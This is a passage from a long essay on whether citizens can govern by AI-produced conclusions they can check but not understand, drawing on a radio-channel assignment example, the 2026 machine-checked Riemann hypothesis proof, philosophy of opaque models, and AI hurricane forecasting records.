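Citizens could get some of this help without understanding anything more. For each of the four hundred transmitters, the radio regulator could ask the AI system whether the others would fit if that one closed. The system would provide an assignment of channels if they would fit and a proof if they wouldn't. The station's owner might find out that closing any one of nine other stations would also solve the problem. She could then make a powerful objection to closing hers without understanding the original proof.

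However, the checker can test only the proposals it is given. An engineer who knew that the stations around the capital were the problem might think of moving one mast, or of having two small stations share a channel at different times of day. An AI system might think of these options too, and of others. But then citizens would depend on the system to tell them what their options were, and the checker would not show that the system had left one out. They could partly protect themselves by asking several systems built by different companies.

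### Arguing with fellow citizens

People who understand a conclusion can explain it to someone who doubts it, answer her objections and sometimes discover that she is right. If they have only checked it, all they can do is tell her to run the program herself. On a purely factual question, that is often better than an argument, because a good explanation can persuade people of something false, while a sound checker gives everyone the same answer however well they argue. If the broadcasters had spent months arguing about whether four hundred transmitters could fit, the proof would let them move on.

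They then move on to a different kind of disagreement. Some broadcasters might accept a little interference in the hills to keep a local station on the air, while others might not. To discuss this sensibly, they need to know how much interference would save how many stations. The system can supply checked answers here too, but someone has to think to ask, and the people who best understand the problem tend to know what to ask. They would also have an advantage over everyone else in the argument, which is a reason to give all sides equal access to the system and help in using it.

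### Judging officials

If a minister says her plan protects as many homes as possible, voters can run the checker to find out whether this is true. They don't need to understand the plan, and they are less likely to believe a confident lie than if they relied on their own reasoning.

But voters also want to know whether officials did their jobs well. Suppose the town could have bought another 1,000 tonnes of steel last year, and the minister didn't bother. A resident who knows that the steel would have protected 150 more homes can see that the minister was negligent. The checker would still correctly report that the plan was the best one possible with the steel the town had. Not every voter has to understand the plan, because journalists and opposition politicians could ask the AI system what more steel would have done, and voters could rely on their findings. But somebody must understand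 enough to think of asking.

### Does understanding matter apart from its uses?

Perhaps citizens should understand public decisions even when they could get all of these benefits in some other way. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, comes close to saying so in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. He argues that popular sovereignty rests on the principle that each of us can compare candidates or policies and reach our own informed conclusion. He thinks that insights are more valuable than answers, and that we should not value the product of learning over the process.

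To test this, suppose two towns adopt the same flood plan after checking it. In the first, the residents understand why it is the best plan. In the second, they don't, but a trustworthy service answers their questions about changes, alternatives and the conduct of officials, and supplies a certificate with every answer. Is the first town more self-governing?

Residents of the second town can still compare proposals and reach conclusions, and they still decide what to protect, a decision Palfrey says AI cannot make for them. But they may know less about what they want. People often change their priorities when they see what they would have to give up, and a resident who understood that saving a field would leave 150 homes unprotected might care less about the field. The service would tell her this if she asked, though, so it could partly replace understanding here too.

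The second town's residents would be much worse off if the service closed, raised its prices or began to refuse certain questions, because they could check its answers but could not produce their own. The first town doesn't have this problem, because its residents would keep what they understood. Self-government plausibly includes some independence from suppliers, and this seems a better reason to care about understanding than the value of insight in itself.

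Pritchard thinks understanding is an achievement, meaning a success that comes from a person's own ability, such as an archer hitting a target through skill. The boy couldn't acquire understanding just by taking his father's word. If achievements are valuable for their own sake, the residents of the first town have something valuable that the others lack. This would be a good reason for a government to pay for schools, museums and clear public explanations. It is a much weaker reason to delay a flood wall, because some people could lose their homes while their neighbours gained understanding.

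Respect is a more serious consideration. A government that has a reason for closing a station and refuses to give it to the owner treats her as someone who doesn't deserve one. Whether states owe their citizens reasons, and of what kind, is a large and separate question. The radio regulator has no plain reason that it could be withholding, but it can still show respect by giving her the proof, helping her run it, and seriously looking for a simpler explanation.

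### Citizens already vote on things they don't understand

A natural objection is that this asks too much. Most voters couldn't explain how a carbon tax or an interest rate works, yet few people conclude that their governments have no right to act.

There is good evidence that people understand less than they think. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain step by step how the policies would work, participants rated their understanding lower. The experiment also suggested that explaining the policies made people's opinions more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated it, they again found the drop in ratings but no change in opinions.

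Ylikoski criticises Khalifa for neglecting the feeling of understanding. He says this feeling is often inaccurate, but people need it to judge when they should learn more. Voters who feel that they understand a policy have little reason to look further. Someone who knows she has only a checked conclusion is at least aware that she can't explain it.

The evidence on whether voters' ignorance does harm is mixed. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Arthur Lupia (1994) studied a Californian ballot with five competing measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. In *Uninformed Votes*, Larry Bartels (1996) estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been as well informed as the best-informed people who resembled them in other ways. An individual voter's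 estimated chance of supporting a given candidate changed by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but he estimated that incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

These findings show that a decision can be legitimate without every citizen understanding it, since otherwise hardly any law would be. They don't show that a democracy can manage when nobody understands. Voters who know nothing about insurance can rely on people who do, and those people can explain a measure, notice its faults and disagree with one another in public. The Californian shortcut worked because insurers knew what each measure would do to their business, so voters could learn something about a measure from whether insurers supported or opposed it.

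Voters can still get some guidance from affected groups and the opposition when a conclusion has been checked but nobody understands it. Broadcasters know what it would mean to lose their stations, and the opposition can check the proof as easily as the government can. But if a rule's effects would take years to appear, and no one could predict any beyond the few a checker had confirmed, the groups it affected wouldn't know whether to support it. Other voters would then learn very little from their opinions.

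## Conclusions that no expert understands

On most public questions somebody understands the answer, even if few voters do. With AI, that may no longer be so. An AI's conclusion may be one that only experts understand, one that nobody understands yet, or one whose reasons are too long or too strange for any human to take in. Recent mathematics has examples of all three. Because people can check mathematical conclusions so thoroughly, these examples also show the effects of not understanding a conclusion that is almost certainly true.

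### What specialists understand and other people don't

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A teenager can follow the statement, but Andrew Wiles' proof from the 1990s takes years of training to read. Number theorists with that training can lecture on the proof, and a doubtful student can question them about any step.

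The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to whether anyone understands the theorem. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard set out to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, provisionally assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, Anthropic's AI model Claude then finished the project in eleven days and about fourteen million lines. Hardly anyone will read those lines, but specialists understand the theorem as well as before.

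Sometimes there is only one specialist. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of proof assistants to check one of his proofs because, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports, nobody else knew the area well enough to make sure it was right. They confirmed it after half a year. Until then, the public could have asked Scholze to explain the proof, but nobody knew enough to contradict him.

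OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 came with a paper as well as Lean code, and specialists recognised its strategy. The European Mathematical Society (2026) said the strategy was closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. AI had done much of the work, but people already knew why an argument of that sort might succeed.

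### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If he was right, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

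On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released 175,187 files of Lean code containing about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written.

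Mathematicians took about a day to satisfy themselves that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through the four questions that Buzzard had proposed earlier that month. Experts had already vetted the statement, which came from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which partly addresses the concern raised by July's kernel bug.

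Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. Drawing on it, Maier reports that the copies of Mathlib's files were identical to the official ones, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second build, cut off from the network, produced the same proof. A few of the slowest runs had not finished by the morning of 22 November, including the check of the whole exported proof by Lean's own kernel. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the successful checkers, perhaps because Lean's checker had by then accepted every file individually. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

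Nobody could explain why the hypothesis was true, including Alpöge. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies one gap in his knowledge as higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetric functions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he relied on a machine-written summary for the parts Claude had worked out, and warned in a footnote that his account of them "might make zero sense". One specialist told Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this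 seriously is the Lean formalization."

If mathematicians had judged Alpöge's claim by his explanation, they would probably have rejected a correct result. This counts against requiring public bodies to act only on findings that come with a good explanation, because that requirement would exclude some truths.

Outsiders had difficulty judging how little anyone understood the proof. Alpöge's note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to release, and newspapers in several countries repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking. He also acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary. None of the checks had depended on the number of pages, but readers who believed that no human could ever follow the proof had relied partly on Alpöge's word.

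### From 17 million lines to six pages

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions. One has 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original, and the other, which is more readable, has about 300,000. Both passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in fifteen steps.

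One central idea, according to Rubinstein's account as summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. The same conflict between divisibility and size appears in whole numbers. A positive whole number that can be halved ten times and still be whole must be at least 1,024, so any assumption that leads to a smaller positive number with this property is false. In the Riemann proof, roughly speaking, the false assumption is that the primes stray too far from their expected distribution, which would make the objects smaller than their divisibility allows.

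On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she proves that if a weighted sum over certain primes always stays below a certain limit, the hypothesis must be true, because even one zero off the line would make the sum swing above that limit. She doesn't prove that the sum does stay below it, which is the hardest part, and relies on the Lean proof for that.

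Longer accounts cover more of the argument. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, but several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can readily follow. Two attempts to rewrite the whole proof in ordinary mathematical prose run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and Root.cz notes that no independent person has yet reviewed either in full. Holtz also had help from ChatGPT. Techno-Science points out that researchers can shorten a formal proof safely because a computer can check each new version. Prose can't be checked this way, so readers of these accounts must still look for mistakes themselves.

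By early December, specialists understood the outline of the proof and some of its steps, but no complete account had gone through human review. It was also unclear how unfamiliar the missing parts would be. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, with a 199-page AI-written paper. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that this earlier proof used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but had not managed to combine. At first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether it contained deep new concepts or mostly existing techniques.

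### Proofs that stay too long

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They then used the computer to show, for each arrangement, that a still smaller map would also need five colours, which is impossible because they had started with the smallest.

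Anyone can understand this plan, and a patient person could check one arrangement. But nobody could reliably check them all by hand, and no simple idea explains why every one works. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in a proof assistant. In the three decades between the first proof and Gonthier's, nobody found one short enough for a person to check unaided.

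On 20 November the Riemann proof looked far more hopeless to understand than the four colour proof ever had, but within five days it had been shortened to less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Nobody could have foreseen this from the first version. A government that says no human can understand a finding is therefore making a prediction, which may prove wrong within a week or still be right after thirty years.

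Explanations also depend on people wanting to find them. Number theorists around the world were interested in the Riemann proof, and the company behind it had a reason to show that its result made sense. The finding about four hundred radio transmitters would attract neither kind of interest. To learn whether the finding had a simple reason, the regulator would probably have to pay someone to look, or ask several AI systems for shorter proofs and publish the best one.

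### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians were unhappy about the result, and their reasons carry over only partly to public decisions. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, proofs give understanding as well as certainty. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. They add that a proof gives people a reason to believe a result without relying on anyone's testimony, since in principle anybody can check it alone.

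People can verify a machine-checked proof without understanding it. A citizen with no training can check the Riemann proof on a computer, which she could never do with Wiles' paper, but she learns no mathematics from it. This is a serious loss for mathematics, whose purpose is understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a lecture in which Terence Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". A radio regulator's job, however, is to keep stations from jamming one another, and a proof that nobody learned anything from could still help it do that.

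Some mathematicians have used the result without waiting for an explanation. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites Alpöge's theorem by the name of its Lean file, together with Sutherland's verification records. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, is more cautious. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Both policies are sensible, because if the theorem turned out to be false, the paper could be withdrawn, but the Institute could not easily recover its money. Similarly, a regulator might act on a checked finding at once if it could easily reverse the decision, and wait if it could not.

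### Chains of overlapping competence

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks that a democracy can divide its labour, with citizens choosing the aims of policy and politicians, officials and experts working out how to achieve them. Citizens then need some assurance that the experts are pursuing those aims, even though they can't follow the experts' reasoning. Part of Christiano's answer is that understanding can pass along a chain of people whose competence overlaps.

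Suppose a hydrologist models floods for a town that is planning flood walls. The town's engineer couldn't have built the model, but she knows enough hydrology to ask why it shows the river rising so slowly. A councillor who used to be a surveyor can follow the engineer, a local reporter can follow the councillor, and residents can follow the reporter. Each person in this chain only needs to understand the one before well enough to notice a bad answer.

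In the radio case this chain never starts. Nobody can tell the regulator's engineer why the transmitters don't fit, so she can't explain it to the minister. People can pass on only that the proof is valid.

However, there is still another chain of people, who understand the checking. In November the developers of Lean could explain it to number theorists such as Buzzard, who could explain it to journalists, and within a few days newspaper readers knew roughly what a kernel was and why several were used. This chain is a real safeguard because the people on it can answer questions, disagree in public, and take the blame if, say, they used an outdated checker.

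Verifying a finding without understanding it has limits, though. Engineers often discover mistakes in the specification because the reason for a finding sounds wrong to them. If the regulator's system had blamed a cluster of stations in one valley, an engineer who had worked there might have replied that the hills block their signals. She could not raise that objection to a proof with no reason she could understand.

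Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when none of them understands the conclusion. When fifty hydrologists examine a flood model and reach the same conclusion by different routes, their agreement is strong evidence. If fifty mathematicians run the same three checkers, their agreement shows that nobody's computer malfunctioned and nobody lied about the result, but they would all miss a flaw the checkers shared.

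### Teams in which nobody understands the whole

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) seems to weaken the whole contrast between human experts and AI. It describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the experiment alone. Some probably didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at the final figure. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or only the team knows it. Mathematics has similar cases. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors.

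If governments may rely on physics of this kind, they can't reasonably insist that one person understand the whole of every conclusion they act on. But each part of the result was understood by someone on the team Hardwig described. A minister who doubted it could have questioned all 99 authors, and for any question, at least one of them could have attempted an answer. On 20 November no group of people could have done the same for the Riemann proof, because parts of it had never been thought through by any human.

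This suggests that a democracy should ask whether a group of people could together answer questions about every part. The Riemann proof may come to meet that standard even if no individual ever masters it. Maynard observed that it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics", so specialists in different areas might each explain a portion. The four colour proof modestly meets the standard, because people understand the plan, the program and any single arrangement they examine. The radio finding fails it if the millions of steps don't divide into parts an engineer can understand.

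In Hardwig's teams, members trust one another, so a mistake can go unnoticed where two specialists' work meets if nobody understands enough of both to see it. A formal proof avoids this problem because a proof checker tests these connections as strictly as every other step. For conclusions too large for one person to understand, the best arrangement is probably to have people who understand the parts and a program that checks that they fit together.

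### Who answers for a conclusion nobody understands

David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it, would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake, and could answer further questions. Holmes doesn't think a language model can do all of these. Alpöge did only some of them, since he took responsibility for a proof but couldn't yet answer many questions about it.

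Companies and publishers have responded differently. OpenAI has put its own name, and no person's, on the results it has posted since May. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each one and disclose how much of it they understand.

A government could adopt Hexagon's rule for conclusions that it acts on. A named official would take responsibility for the specification, the choice of checkers and the decision to rely on the result, and would state publicly that nobody could yet explain why it was true. Voters could fairly blame her for an error in the list of interfering stations, or for failing to ask whether closing a different station would work, but not for being unable to give a reason that nobody had. The rule would also stop a minister from implying that experts understood the finding when they had only run the program. An engineer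 who later discovered why the transmitters don't fit could tell the named official.

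## Opaque models in science that governments already use

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, governments were acting on the results of computer models that take far too many steps for a person to check. Meteorologists, epidemiologists and engineers run these models, and officials close schools or evacuate coastal towns based on their predictions, which come without a proof or certificate. Most AI conclusions that reach a minister will probably be more like these predictions than like the finding about the radio transmitters, so it matters why people rely on such models and when that reliance is justified.

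### Kinds of opacity

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's widely used definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. So a tax calculation may be opaque to a taxpayer but clear to her accountant, and it stops being opaque to the taxpayer once she learns the rules.

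Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque when it is impossible for a person, given her nature, to know all of these elements. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean beyond what human beings can do with limited time and limited minds, since there is no contradiction in the idea of someone reading a trillion steps. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or she may have every step and be unable to survey them. The first Riemann proof was opaque in this second way, but the theorem itself was not, since shorter proofs are helping people to understand it.

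By this definition ordinary weather models are essentially opaque too, because a supercomputer does more arithmetic for one forecast than a person could check in a lifetime. Meteorologists still feel that they know these models much better than they know AI models. Kathleen Creel's account of transparency helps to explain why. She distinguishes three things that people may or may not be able to see:

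- the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs
- the way the program's code carries out those rules
- the run, meaning what happened when one machine ran the program on one set of data

Meteorologists know the rules of a physics-based weather model, since the equations for moving air are in textbooks. Programmers can read its code, though perhaps no one person knows all of it. But neither group can follow the calculations the model performs when it runs.

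A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match past examples. Engineers can read every weight, but nobody writes the network's rules. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains that nobody can tell afterwards which rules the weights amount to or how they carry them out. If a forecaster doubts that a physics-based model deals correctly with wind shear, the change of wind with height that tears storms apart, a programmer can find the relevant lines of code. Nobody knows where to look for the corresponding part of a neural network, or whether it has one.

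### Relying on a process because it is reliable

Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in believing a model's results without surveying its steps. They adapt a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and they give four grounds for thinking a model reliable:

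- Engineers test it. They check that the program solves its equations correctly, which they call verification in a narrower sense than the one used so far, and that its results match measurements, which they call validation.
- Models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of them tracking individual people and the other whole regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10 per cent.
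- The techniques used to build it have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts judge its assumptions and results to be reasonable. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak ground on its own.

Goldman did not require people to know that their method is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting their tests, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. A more practical objection is that a model's reliability depends on the task and the conditions. The same model may predict a storm's path well and its strength badly, and do better in one ocean than another. A minister who wanted to use it could describe its task in whichever way made it look most reliable, and the theory has no rule for deciding which description to use. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing separate results for each job it gives the model.

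Reliance also depends on who does the testing. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) attribute people's trust in poorly understood medicines to clinical trials and to a regulator they believe wants to protect them. They acknowledge that institutions can abuse this trust.

An agency might try to make an opaque model more acceptable by attaching an explanation to it. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of the usual tools, which fit a simple model to the opaque one near a single case. The simple model may not match the opaque one elsewhere, so an explanation of why one applicant was refused a loan may be wrong for the next.

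### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a machine-learning model is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what they understand. She contrasts this with a network that supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. It is about as opaque, but there is little independent evidence for the connection its makers proposed.

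For a government, this suggests spending less effort on looking inside the model and more on researching its subject. But it is often hard to know which connection a model uses without looking inside. Suppose doctors had laid a ruler beside the moles that worried them before photographing them. A network trained on the photographs might learn to detect rulers, and the research on moles would then not support its conclusions. Creel wants transparency partly so that such flukes can be detected. Testers can sometimes find them without looking inside the model, for example by removing the rulers, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

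### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede thinks scientists can often avoid the problem, because it doesn't matter how they found an idea if they justify it in some other way. His best example concerns knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string and describe both by geometric measurements and by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. Researchers who suspected a connection between the two trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found knots that violated it, amended it and proved the result without referring to the network.

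He also describes an earthquake study in which a neural network predicted where aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities previously thought irrelevant explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can judge a theory that includes these quantities by the usual standards of their field.

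A government could often work in this way. If an AI system suggested that a town's floods begin at a particular culvert, engineers could inspect the culvert. The system would still influence the decision, because people justify only the ideas they are considering, and the engineers might never look at a better idea that the system had left out.

The larger difficulty is that officials often have to act on a model's output before anyone can confirm it. A hurricane forecast, for example, can't be proved correct before the hurricane arrives. Duede argues that past accuracy alone doesn't meet the standard most disciplines set for a finding, and that for now only seeing how the network works inside could close the gap. This seems too strict for forecasting, where methods are ordinarily judged by whether their forecasts come true.

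### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and issues a new forecast every six hours. After each season it compares the forecasts with what the storms did and publishes the errors, along with those of the models its forecasters consult. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) reported in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks set accuracy records at every range in 2024. The centre brought AI-based weather models into its live forecasting the next year, so the new models had a high standard to meet.

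*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the first season with those models. The errors below are average distances between the predicted and actual positions of Atlantic storms, converted to kilometres. Each column compares forecasters and models on the same cases.

| | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
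| Google DeepMind (AI) | 49 | 123 | 321 |
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| European model (physics-based) | 70 | 190 | 323 |
| US global model (physics-based) | 85 | 238 | 671 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

Up to three days ahead, the model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did better than the human forecasters and much better than the physics-based models. At five days the official forecast and the European model were about as accurate. Its advantage in the eastern Pacific was greatest at long range, where its average five-day error was 162 kilometres against 207 for the official forecast. It did less well on wind speed. Its three-day errors equalled the official ones in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific they averaged 24 kilometres an hour against the forecasters' 19.

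These figures are less conclusive than they look. The model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms, so the 103 three-day forecasts come from at most eleven storms. Those forecasts are not independent of one another, because a model that is wrong about a storm at noon will often be wrong about it again six hours later. The official forecast is not independent of the model either, because forecasters see the model's output before they issue it.

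The National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors, so outsiders can check what officials claim. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett encourages people to focus on the official forecast because it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. This is broadly true of the Atlantic for 2023 to 2025, among models with a three-year record, but the centre's tables show that it was not true of storm tracks in 2025.

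The centre's figures for 2026 should appear next spring, but James Franklin, who used to run one of its branches, has already compiled forecast errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were only about as good as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best.

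### From a forecast to an evacuation

Hurricane Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, tested this reliance. Three days before it struck, the main physics-based models predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted Florida. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters followed the AI model closely from the start. Michael Brennan, the centre's director, cited the physics-based models' inconsistency and the AI model's record. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that at least four people died and more than 670,000 customers lost power.

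The forecasters did not simply copy the model. Infobae adds that their estimates of the storm's strength were 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than DeepMind's, and that the model had predicted the path of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific poorly. But the forecasters could not say why it was right about Isaias. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told KJZZ (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026), "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", and said the same of wrong forecasts.

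The centre does not order evacuations, which is the job of state and local officials. It issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive and a warning about 36 hours before. Clearing a crowded coast can take a day or more, so officials depend on forecasts made two or three days ahead. At that range, the 2025 errors of the US global model and DeepMind's differed by 115 kilometres on average, which could mean emptying the wrong counties. (How likely a disaster must be before officials order people to leave is a further question, which no forecast answers.)

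Officials also see the forecasters' record in the cone on hurricane maps, which shows where a storm's centre will probably go. Forecasters build the cone by drawing a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. For an Atlantic forecast three days ahead in 2026, the radius was 176 kilometres, whether the storm was easy or hard to predict. The 2026 cone is based mostly on forecasts from before 2025, so if AI has made forecasts better, the cone will be too wide for a few years.

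Officials need forecasts that are consistent as well as accurate. If a forecast jumps back and forth, they may order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. Forecasters therefore adjust their predictions gradually, even though this makes them somewhat less accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were smaller overall than those of the official forecast, but its predictions jumped erratically. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average distance errors don't measure consistency, so the centre measures it separately. The forecasters themselves decide how much accuracy to give up for consistency, which is a judgement about what the public needs.

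### What a record cannot show

One AI model's forecasting record does not establish the reliability of another. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns against treating AI hurricane models as interchangeable. The European weather centre's AI model had seemed promising in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simply assuming typical behaviour for the time of year. Its developers introduced a correction in August. Google has also released new versions of its own model, and an old version's errors are only indirect evidence about a new one. Testers can run the new version on past storms, but they must make sure it was not trained on those storms.

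A track record is also weak evidence of how well a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. In 2026 forecasters predicted months ahead that there would be a very strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that suppresses Atlantic hurricanes. Colorado State University's researchers still greatly overestimated the Atlantic season's activity, which they measure by combining the strength and duration of storms. In April they expected 73 per cent of the average. According to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026), they had lowered this to 41 per cent by August, and the result was 16 per cent. Wind shear over much of the region had reached record levels.

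A forecast for a whole season is much harder than a forecast of one storm's path, and DeepMind's model outperformed the others in the same unusual year. So unusual conditions don't always make a model fail, but forecasters can't tell beforehand from its record whether they will. Physics-based models have some advantage here, because the laws of motion apply to a storm unlike any before it, while patterns learned from old storms may not. Hogsett's related reason for using both kinds is that they make different types of error. If they disagree, forecasters at least know the forecast is uncertain.

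A forecasting record is also unusually informative for hurricanes because neither the forecast nor an evacuation changes the storm. Most policies, like the town's flood walls, are meant to change what officials are predicting. Suppose a model accurately predicts which houses will flood by detecting sandbags, which owners put out when their houses are in danger. A council that removed the sandbags to reduce flooding would make it worse, even if the model's record was perfect. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic models, which relied on patterns in how people had behaved under old policies even though people change their behaviour when the policy changes. To find out what a policy will do, a government has to try it, preferably on a small scale, or understand the causes well enough to work out the effects.

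A proof doesn't depend on past cases. The radio regulator's proof covers every way of assigning thirty channels to four hundred transmitters, including those nobody has tried. It would be just as sound if the AI system had failed a hundred times before, whereas a weather model with that record would deserve no confidence.

But the regulator's decision still depends partly on track records. People trust the proof checkers partly because they have been used for years, and July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture weakened that trust. The list of which transmitters interfere with which comes from engineers' methods for predicting how radio waves travel over hills. People trust those methods because their predictions have been right before.

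## Why a confirmed finding does not settle a policy

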